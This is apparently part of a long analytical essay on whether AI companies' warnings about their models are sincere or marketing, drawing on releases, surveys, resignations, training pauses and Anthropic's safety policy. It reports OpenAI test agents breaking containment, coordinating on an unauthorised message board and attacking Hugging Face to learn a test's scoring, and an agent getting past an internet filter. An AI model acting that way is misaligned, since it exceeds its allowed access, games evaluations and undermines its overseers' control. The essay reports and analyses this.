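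In April, Anthropic withheld an entire model from ordinary customers, including its ability to write reports or ordinary software, whereas OpenAI withheld one set of abilities and sold the rest. This difference is relevant to the charge that companies use fear to keep control, because withholding a whole model gives the developer power over far more than the dangerous part. But OpenAI's approach depends on filters that can reliably tell an attacker's request from a defender's, and Anthropic had said in June that no developer it knew of had filters good enough.

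Under both policies, the company itself judges how dangerous its model is, chooses who may use the dangerous abilities and can change its mind. By October the policies had also become similar in practice, since Anthropic was selling models with cyber safeguards to the public and giving approved security professionals a less restricted version. In April, Altman had allowed for such releases, so OpenAI didn't break a promise by releasing Astra. But if choosing who may use a dangerous model is a sign of fear-based marketing, the Astra release shows that sign too.

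### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could carry out cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR, which grew out of the team that ran the GPT-4 test, published an independent investigation the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

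People disagree about whether the incident revealed dangerous AI or careless engineers. An opinion article in Townhall blames the engineers. It quotes Akhil Verghese, the founder of an AI software company, who says the agents did exactly what they were told and that OpenAI had failed to contain them. Abhi Kumar, who co-founded another AI company, told Townhall that "nobody was watching what the agents were doing while it ran". The article concludes that existing negligence and product liability law can deal with many such failures, and repeats the charge that large companies want rules to keep competitors out.

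Some of the reported facts are doubtful. Townhall reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed what was happening and let the test continue, which contradicts Kumar's remark that nobody was watching. Townhall's report is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that it took a week to trace the attack to its own agents. Verghese says the agents were trying to get the answers, but METR thought they were mainly trying to understand the scoring. Kumar describes an agent that could not finish a spreadsheet task, which doesn't match the cyber test, so he may have been talking about a different incident.

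The main point about containment still holds, because OpenAI was testing offensive skills and its agents should not have had a route to a real company's computers. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and METR's account does not suggest that they were rebelling or trying to survive.

Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain what they did next or make them less dangerous. In the GPT-4 test of 2023, the researchers deliberately gave the model money, accounts and a route to the outside world, and it could not log in to a website before a puzzle expired. Poor containment was fairly harmless with that model. By July 2026, a similar mistake let hundreds of agents attack a real company.

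"They did what they were told" is also less reassuring than Verghese intends. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They pursued their goal in a way that their developer had not intended and did not notice in time. People who warn about loss of control often worry about exactly this kind of failure, which doesn't require a machine with a will of its own.

The incident supports the warnings, because agents did serious damage without anyone asking them to. It also weakens the careful-developer argument, since OpenAI, one of the companies asking for the public's trust, could not keep its own agents inside a test. Anthropic is in no position to criticize OpenAI, since its first explanation for its own models' break-ins was much like Verghese's.

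### Checking a model that few people can use

The table sets out how the main claims have fared.

| Claim | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could flood the internet with deceptive text | Not borne out for GPT-2 | OpenAI's monitoring, then public release |
| GPT-4 deceived a worker into helping it | True, but misleading without the human help | ARC's transcript |
| Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws | Mostly confirmed where people have checked | Security firms, partners and maintainers |
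| Mythos Preview can carry out cyberattacks by itself | Confirmed for small, badly defended networks | AI Security Institute |
| AI now surpasses all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws | Uncheckable so far | Anthropic's own tests and examples |
| A general release of Mythos Preview in April would have caused severe harm | Uncheckable | None, since it never happened |
| Astra has dangerous cyber skills | Supported in simulation | AI Security Institute |
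| OpenAI's agents attacked a real company | Confirmed | Hugging Face, METR and OpenAI |

The later warnings have held up better than the early ones, partly because the models have improved and partly because the claims have become easier to test. It is hard to measure within a few months whether a model could lower the cost of disinformation, but testers can observe whether it completes a simulated attack.

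Restricted access makes reported dangers harder to check. The developer chooses who sees the model, so the first outsiders to see it tend to be its partners and customers. With GPT-2, OpenAI shared the larger models with four research organisations after long negotiations over legal agreements, while most academics had to wait. Testers may also get a different version from the one released. ARC could not retrain GPT-4 for its tests or examine the version OpenAI eventually sold, so its reassuring result applied to models that the public never used.

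Keeping unrepaired flaws secret is justified because publishing them would help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the totals. Without revealing any flaw, Anthropic could have said in April how many findings its contractors had rejected. It did release an unusual amount of other information about the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the model card ran to 244 pages and was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. But the card gave only Anthropic's account, and few people outside the partnership could repeat any of the tests.

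The AI Security Institute's tests were more useful than hundreds of additional pages would have been, because the institute designed them itself, ran them on several companies' models and published the failures. But the tests depend on the developers' cooperation. An outsider who suspects that a developer has exaggerated a danger, or missed a worse one, can't insist on seeing the model. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run work like Project Glasswing. If that body could also choose its own testers and publish their results without the developer's approval, people would have less need to take the developer's word.

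## Whether the executives believe their warnings

An independent test can confirm that a model is dangerous, but it can't show whether the executive who announced the danger was worried about it. Critics who call the warnings a sales trick usually assume the executive wasn't worried. Alexander replied to these critics on 15 October 2026, a month after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. He points to worried experts outside the companies and to executives who gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and he argues that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

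### Experts outside the companies

Alexander's main evidence about outsiders is a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers about the future several times. The 1,580 respondents in the 2024 round had all presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

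The survey has weaknesses that Alexander doesn't discuss. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* and a Czech news report, 1,489 people answered the extinction question, with a median estimate of 10 per cent and a mean of 18, but only about a tenth of the researchers contacted replied. If half of those who replied gave 10 per cent or more, only about 5 per cent of those contacted are known to hold that view. Those who didn't reply may be just as worried, but people who already think about catastrophe have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it.

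The answers are estimates of either extinction or a permanent loss of power, which humans could survive. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of the questions came from an "existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would come to outperform people. The share who put the chance of such an outcome at 10 per cent or more ranged from 38 to 51 per cent depending on the wording, so at least a large minority was worried under every version.

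Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3 per cent of researchers raised existential risk, although a larger group worried about controlling future advanced AI. The two surveys can both be right, because a researcher may put the chance of disaster at one in ten when asked and still worry mostly about how companies and governments use today's systems. The share who raised existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry. If companies had invented the danger to help their sales, their own researchers should have raised it more often.

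Opinion may have hardened since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

Alexander's best-known outsiders are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Both have kept up their warnings. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", although nobody knew how to estimate it. In March, Bengio had told Canada's House of Commons that models able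 to evade human control were on the horizon. LeCun isn't worried. Alexander points out that he runs a $3 billion AI company, but having a stake in an AI company doesn't prove either LeCun or Amodei wrong.

Alexander is right that outsiders share the fear, but some outsiders with relevant expertise reject the warnings. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, who objects that nobody can prove or disprove such predictions. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could easily make a virus capable of wiping out humanity, since the whole assembly fails if one piece is out of place. Both dispute whether the warnings are accurate.

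### Who pays the outsiders

Critics also question how independent the worried outsiders are. In a hostile column for The Blaze, Wilcox (2026) traces money from Anthropic's early investors to groups that warn about AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, backed Anthropic and helps fund a centre that places journalists in newsrooms to cover AI. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021 and also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

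These links are a good reason for journalists and non-profits to disclose their funding, but they don't show that the investors paid for an opinion. An investor who fears AI might well fund both researchers who study the danger and the company he thinks most careful out of that fear. The links also can't explain the answers of hundreds of academics at conferences.

Personal connections may matter more than money. Alexander's list of people who left the companies includes Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that tested GPT-4. In September 2026 Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). But in mid-2017 he and Amodei made up OpenAI's entire safety team. People who worked together and read the same arguments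 can all be honest, but their views aren't independent.

That shared background may also have affected what outsiders left unsaid. *What just happened?*, an essay critical of the AI safety community, complains that people in the community hardly criticised the companies until recently. If so, their earlier silence about who should be building AI is much weaker evidence than their agreement about the danger.

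### What the executives said before they had companies

Amodei has the strongest record. On 27 October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he took part in a conversation about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's strategy, which the institute published in 62 pages. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, also took part. OpenAI did not exist yet, and Amodei had no product to promote. But the conversation was about how a small non-profit should deal with a risk, which is not "the exact same" warning that he gives now. It shows that he took the risk seriously, though he could have done so and still thought it very unlikely.

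By July 2017 he was working at OpenAI, and he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety and that he hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of Hedley's presentation to OpenAI's executives. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. He recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win.

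This is better evidence of belief than the podcast, because Hedley was trying to persuade colleagues in private and the plan had no obvious use as publicity. The plan also closely resembles what Amodei proposed in public nine years later. He had been working on something similar since before Anthropic had any shares, which is evidence against the idea that his call for coordination in September 2026 was a scheme to raise their price.

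Altman's record is harder to interpret. In a February 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and the following month he recommended that governments regulate it. He gave these warnings before OpenAI existed, but only months before he emailed Musk about starting an AI project. That gap is too short to show whether his fear was separate from his ambition to start one.

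Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014 that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", a remark that Neuron Makers' *Anti-hype* recounts. This was more than a year before OpenAI's launch and almost nine years before he founded xAI. He did not run an AI company then, though he had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. His later career also shows that an early warning predicts little about a person's conduct.

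### Would it be a stupid plot?

A company that wanted only to sell software could choose an easier message than human extinction, and the warnings have contributed to a public backlash. Anthropic's quarrel with the White House also suggests that its warnings are more than a sales tactic. David Sacks accused the company of pursuing a sophisticated strategy, but *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* remarks that a truly sophisticated one probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government. The same article reports that OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal orders for documents or testimony, to non-profits that campaign for AI safety, which suggests that OpenAI, at least, was not working with the campaigners.

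This is the weakest of Alexander's arguments, because companies often carry out bad plans. Executives who warned about AI in 2019 or 2023 could not have known how the public would feel in 2026. A message that repels voters may also attract investors or researchers, whom a company may care about more. Nor does the messaging require a plot, since a company whose leaders hold many honest opinions can repeat the ones that turn out to be useful.

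### How honest beliefs can serve a company

The main problem with treating early sincerity as a complete defence is that an executive who feared AI in 2013 may still fear it in 2026 and also know that a well-timed warning will help a bill, a share sale or a recruitment drive. Brockman combined fear of AI with tactical calculation in his 2018 email about the moral high ground.

Interests can also shape beliefs without anyone lying. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. It is awkward for a company that builds AI to believe that AI is dangerous, and much more convenient to believe that its competitors are worse, so outsiders have more reason to suspect self-interest in the second belief.

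The companies also tend to attract and keep people who believe the warnings. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. People who see no danger have less reason to join a safety team, and those who think the companies are making things worse have a reason to quit. Those who remain will tend to believe both that AI is dangerous and that their employer is helping to reduce the danger.

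Palisade also introduced selection bias by approaching people through its contacts, and it acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. This bias makes the interviews poor evidence about how dangerous AI is, but it isn't a reason to think the speakers are dishonest. Another DeepMind researcher, Mary Phuong, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

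Coxon's resignation posts provide unusually direct evidence on both sincerity and control. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. A company using fear as marketing would sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon did not name the executives, so this depends on his word. But Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he himself put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with human intentions, which would be an unlikely admission if the aim were to advertise Anthropic as a careful developer.

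In the same posts, Coxon wrote of Anthropic's staff that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Jensen Huang had attributed a similar view to Amodei, and Anthropic denied it. Coxon was reporting what he heard from colleagues, not company policy, and he did not mean to portray them as cynics. If he is right, sincere fear is part of why the company wants to stay ahead. Others who share the fear draw a different conclusion. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in Palisade's series, left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

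### What the pauses cost

Executives' actions may be better evidence of what they believe than their words, which can't settle the question. An action is a costly signal of a belief if someone who didn't hold the belief would lose too much by taking it. Even an action that requires a large sacrifice is weak evidence of belief if a cynical executive would have done the same thing to avoid a lawsuit.

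After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

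OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In November Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News.

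Each pause left a company with expensive computers doing less valuable work and gave its competitors time to catch up. Outsiders can't reliably estimate either loss. They also rely largely on the companies for information about how long the pauses lasted and what they covered. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face confirms the reason for OpenAI's first pause, but not that the training stopped. The embedded evaluators that both companies have promised to accept could check the next pause.

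The August pause probably cost OpenAI less than it appears, since the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 16 days after announcing it. Shelving the next version looks more expensive. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests. Cancelling a release means giving up sales. Customers can see that the product hasn't arrived, but not the test results or how much the company expected to earn.

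OpenAI might have shelved the release even if it cared only about profit. Its agents had already broken into another business, senators were asking questions, and corporate customers don't want software that ignores its instructions. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI took the failure seriously, but weaker evidence that its executives fear extinction. The November delay fits ordinary self-interest less well, because it affected a model that did not yet exist and so could not yet have caused embarrassment. However, it also came when Anthropic was trying to win back critics of its draft bill.

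### What Coxon gave up

Employees who resign usually face a clearer personal loss. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Alexander writes that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. When the terms became public, Altman said OpenAI would not take back shares that employees had already earned. The relevant loss for judging Kokotajlo's sincerity is the one he expected when he refused.

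Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic four months, and that employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares. He therefore had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still held shares in OpenAI. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. That may be right, given what Anthropic was worth when it listed, but Coxon disclosed no figure, and the account of the terms is his own. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) repeats a claim, based on a photograph from a July conference, that he had worked there less than two months. If so, he was further from owning the shares, but he still gave up the chance to own them.

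Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that his sudden fame would also give him more choices as he hoped to move into independent commentary or auditing. He had almost no public profile when he resigned, so he could hardly have counted on that fame.

The main dispute is about who helped Coxon. He had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted on 8 September. The next day Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he answered, "Not at all." Pirate Wires, a technology publication, later obtained an email dated the day of that interview in which the communications firm DEY. tried to book him for another. Two people with direct knowledge told Pirate Wires that the firm was working with him. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*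 (2026) adds that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to coincide with Coxon's publicity.

Coxon told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it. He acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to spread the post, but said he did so afterwards. The email doesn't contradict that account, because it dates from the following day. The advance bookings for Soares are harder to explain unless someone at the firm knew about the announcement beforehand. Baier had not limited his question to the time before the post, so if Pirate Wires is right, the answer "Not at all" was at best misleading.

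That makes Coxon less reliable about his own publicity, but it doesn't show that he was acting for Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the investigation did not establish that his warnings were fabricated. DEY.'s clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks companies like Anthropic will kill everyone if they succeed, and Timnit Gebru, known for her work on AI ethics. Activists who want to stop a company have their own reasons to publicise a resignation from it.

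Townhall suggests a financial link back to Anthropic, because Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Moskovitz's, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. A modest grant four years earlier is a weak explanation for giving up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports Coxon's account that he decided on his own to leave and then took advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly amplified what he said. The publicity was organised, but that is compatible with a sincere warning.

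### Racing while warning

The companies kept raising money and releasing models while issuing their warnings. On 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and in November it sold a record amount of shares. Wilcox calls it staggering hypocrisy to warn of doom while building and selling frontier models.

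Executives who thought nobody should build the models would be hypocrites for building them. But someone who sincerely accepts the careful-developer argument will raise money and release models, as will someone who cares only about money, so an observer can't tell from this conduct which of them is running the company.

It does show how much weight they give to the risk compared with losing their position. According to SMARTmania, Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally. None of the pauses so far has taken a company out of the race. An executive who stopped for good while competitors continued would give much stronger evidence that she believes her warnings, though under the careful-developer argument she would also be making a mistake.

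### How much the evidence should change someone's mind

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, offers a way to combine these clues. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 50 per cent chance that a company's warnings are mainly strategic and 50 per cent that they are mainly sincere. She then learns that its founder gave similar warnings before the company existed. She puts the probability of finding such warnings at 0.3 if he is strategic and 0.9 if he is sincere.

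She multiplies each starting chance by the matching probability, which gives 0.15 for strategic warnings and 0.45 for sincere ones. She then divides 0.15 by the total of 0.60, so the chance that the warnings are mainly strategic falls to 25 per cent.

Next she learns that the company has dropped a costly promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. She gives this a probability of 0.6 if the company is strategic and 0.3 if it is sincere, since a sincere company might also give way under pressure. Multiplying by her earlier probabilities gives 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for strategic and 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 for sincere. The probability that the company is strategic is now 0.15 divided by the total, 0.375, or 40 per cent.

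| New evidence | Probability if strategic | Probability if sincere | Chance of "mainly strategic" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% |
| Warnings that predate the company | 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% |
| A dropped costly promise | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| Another alarming speech | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40% |

A speech warning about AI doesn't help distinguish sincere executives from strategic ones, however eloquent or terrifying it is, because both would probably give it. The same is true of another funding round. A training pause after a serious accident is slightly better evidence. If the probability of a pause is 0.7 for a strategic company and 0.8 for a sincere one, a pause lowers the chance that the company is strategic from 40 per cent to about 37.

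Amodei's podcast in 2017 adds much less evidence than his conversation in 2013, because a man who worried about AI in 2013 was likely to say so again in 2017. If the observer treated the two as independent, giving each a probability of 0.3 if he doesn't believe his warnings and 0.9 if he does, her probability that he doesn't believe them would fall too far, from 50 per cent to 10.

The result also depends heavily on the starting point. Because the early warnings and the dropped promise partly cancel out, someone who starts at 80 per cent ends at about 73, and someone who starts at 20 per cent ends at about 14. These two people can agree on every fact and probability in the table and still disagree about whether the executives believe their warnings.

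## Whether alarm is easier to raise early and relax later

People who suspect the companies of strategy can also point to the order of events. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and later released it, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and then widened access in steps. A company might behave like this if it had learned that alarm is easiest to raise while a technology is new and can be relaxed once it has served its purpose. The argument for that view has four premises:

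1. Early claims about a technology are hard to check.
2. The audience has no experience of the technology to compare them with.
3. Rules and market positions that a company gains early tend to last.
4. The company can soften its message once it has what it wanted.

The first two premises fit 2019 better than 2026. Few people had used a language model when OpenAI announced GPT-2. By the time Mythos Preview was announced, hundreds of millions had tried a chatbot, and a government institute tested the model within weeks. Market positions have also been short-lived, since others soon matched both models.

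The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), an article on a marketing trade site, makes a similar argument about brands. It argues that danger made the companies look important to early enthusiasts, but that this appeal fades because corporate buyers don't want to lose their jobs for choosing a reckless supplier. It offers no sales figures. It also calls fear "unusually sticky" and predicts that people will remember the first pitch, which contradicts the premise that a company can soften its message when it likes.

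### Restrictions, laws and fears

How easily alarm can be relaxed depends on what it has produced. A company can lift its own restrictions almost at will. Anthropic's board can approve changes to the company's safety policy without any outsider's consent. It first consults a trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission, and the company has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

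Laws are much harder to loosen. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government expands during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not all the way back, which he called the ratchet effect. When a war or a depression begins, the public wants action, and the government creates agencies, taxes and legal powers. It ends some of them after the emergency, but others survive because officials and businesses that benefit from them defend them, courts have approved them, and voters have got used to them. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control wartime commerce, and President Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close every bank in the country.

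Higgs studied emergencies that had already begun, whereas most warnings about AI concern disasters that haven't happened. Some government powers also end quickly. The War Industries Board, which had directed much of American manufacturing, closed within two months of the 1918 armistice. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI with a signature. But Congress didn't deregulate the airlines until about forty years after it created the board that Stigler complained about.

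The ratchet supports the premise that early rules last, but it also makes requesting them risky for a company. Altman requested a licensing agency in 2023, then called prior approval disastrous in May 2025. If Congress had created the agency, by then it would have had a staff, a budget and licence holders who wanted to keep newcomers out. OpenAI might have welcomed that barrier, but it would also have faced a regulator that could stop its next model. A company that expects to change its mind does better with voluntary restrictions, which it can end by itself. The timing argument therefore fits the charge about control better than the charge that companies use laws to keep competitors out.

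Companies have even less power over public fear. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in "Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy" (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He and his colleagues had asked 103 students how much each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear power station would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much stronger effect than good news. Slovic thought this was partly because an accident is a definite event, while safe operation is mostly a lack of events. He also thought that people find bad news more believable, and that those who distrust an organisation avoid the contact that might change their minds.

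Students' reactions to invented news are modest evidence, and later research on genetically modified food found that people's existing attitudes affect how they take good and bad news. Slovic measured trust in managers, which is different from fear of a technology. But when the executives who raised an alarm want to withdraw it, people who distrust them have little reason to feel reassured. The only good news that raised the students' trust much was the creation of a board of local people with the legal power to shut the power station down. If the control charge is right, AI companies will resist that kind of arrangement.

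### When a false alarm is the right decision

A company that restricts a model and later lifts the restriction may simply have been careful. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that releasing a new model now would cause $1 billion of harm, and that a delay costing $20 million would reveal any danger in time to prevent the harm. Releasing the model at once has an expected cost of $100 million, so waiting saves $80 million on average. At these costs, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 2 per cent.

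Nine times in ten, however, the company will find nothing, lift the restriction and appear to have raised a false alarm. If it restricts ten unrelated models this way, there is a 35 per cent chance that none will turn out to be dangerous, and the policy would still have been right in that case.

Another company might announce a 10 per cent chance of harm while privately, and correctly, estimating 1 per cent. It expects only $10 million of harm, so the $20 million delay isn't worth it for safety alone, though the publicity might justify the rest of the cost. It too will lift nearly all its restrictions. An observer who initially thinks the company is equally likely to be honest or exaggerating should put the chance of exaggeration at only about 55 per cent after two harmless models, and about 72 per cent after ten. Frontier developers have publicly held back only a handful of models, so their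 record of lifting restrictions can't yet show whether they exaggerate.

There is also an innocent reason for raising the alarm early, which is that waiting for proof of harm may leave it too late to act. David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change but its harms are hard to foresee, and that by the time the harms are plain, too many people depend on it for change to be easy.

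### Recombinant DNA

Biologists raised an early alarm in the 1970s and later relaxed it. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work.

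In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause and match the precautions to the estimated danger. They also said the precautions should be strictest at first and change as knowledge improved. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, turned these ideas into rules in June 1976. It banned some experiments and required others to use sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

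The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. Infectious disease specialists concluded in 1977 that the usual laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Other researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The NIH loosened its rules in 1978 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed few special precautions.

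By then the research also had commercial value. Genentech, founded in 1976, got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978 and sold shares to the public in 1980. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the interests of scientists and industry, as well as the evidence, affected the outcome, and that experts reached reassuring conclusions partly by defining the hazards narrowly. Biologists also lobbied successfully against bills in Congress that would have made the rules law.

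The case partly supports both Higgs and his critics, since the NIH still has rules for this research but they are much lighter than before. It is also evidence that public fear can fade. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It let the work resume under local rules after a panel of residents studied the question, and the city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

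The innocent explanation is credible here because the biologists had said beforehand that the rules would loosen as knowledge improved, and because researchers then tested the danger they had feared. A public agency also made the decision, although it funded the research and so had a stake in the outcome. If the NIH had loosened the rules without new evidence, at the moment Genentech needed it to, the early alarm and later relaxation would look like strategy. AI companies can be judged in the same way, by whether a restriction ended after new tests or after commercial pressure, and whether the company had said in advance what would end it.

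### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed capability levels, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. It called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

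Anthropic loosened some details before it dropped the pledge. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In March 2025 it gave up a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below. On 14 May 2025 it added more kinds of insider, including sophisticated employees, to the attackers that its next level of security did not have to stop. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused it of retreating. Anthropic said it made the change because criminals were more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal the model. That may be correct, but the company lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it, as it activated that level later the same month.

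On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that had no general pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low but could not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, partly because more powerful models existed by the time it ended. Second, politicians had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone; the research institute RAND had described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

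CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) called the change a response to competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an Anthropic executive's remark to Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy itself is less definite about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a world in which a careful developer pauses, careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research, but it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic removed a restriction because of pressure it expected, before the restriction had forced it to stop.

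Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that the change was above all about "learning from design flaws". He had been pressing for it for about a year and did not think the poor prospects for regulation were new. He thinks a company's staff work harder when its goals are achievable. The old policy had pushed Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, but protecting its models from the best state-backed hackers would have required a pause of perhaps several years.

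Karnofsky also says that under the old policy, declaring a model dangerous enough could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. A company in that position has a reason to play danger down, so an alarm is believable if the company raises it despite the risk of having to stop. Without the pledge, Anthropic can report danger more honestly, as Karnofsky hopes, but it can also raise an alarm with much less risk to itself.

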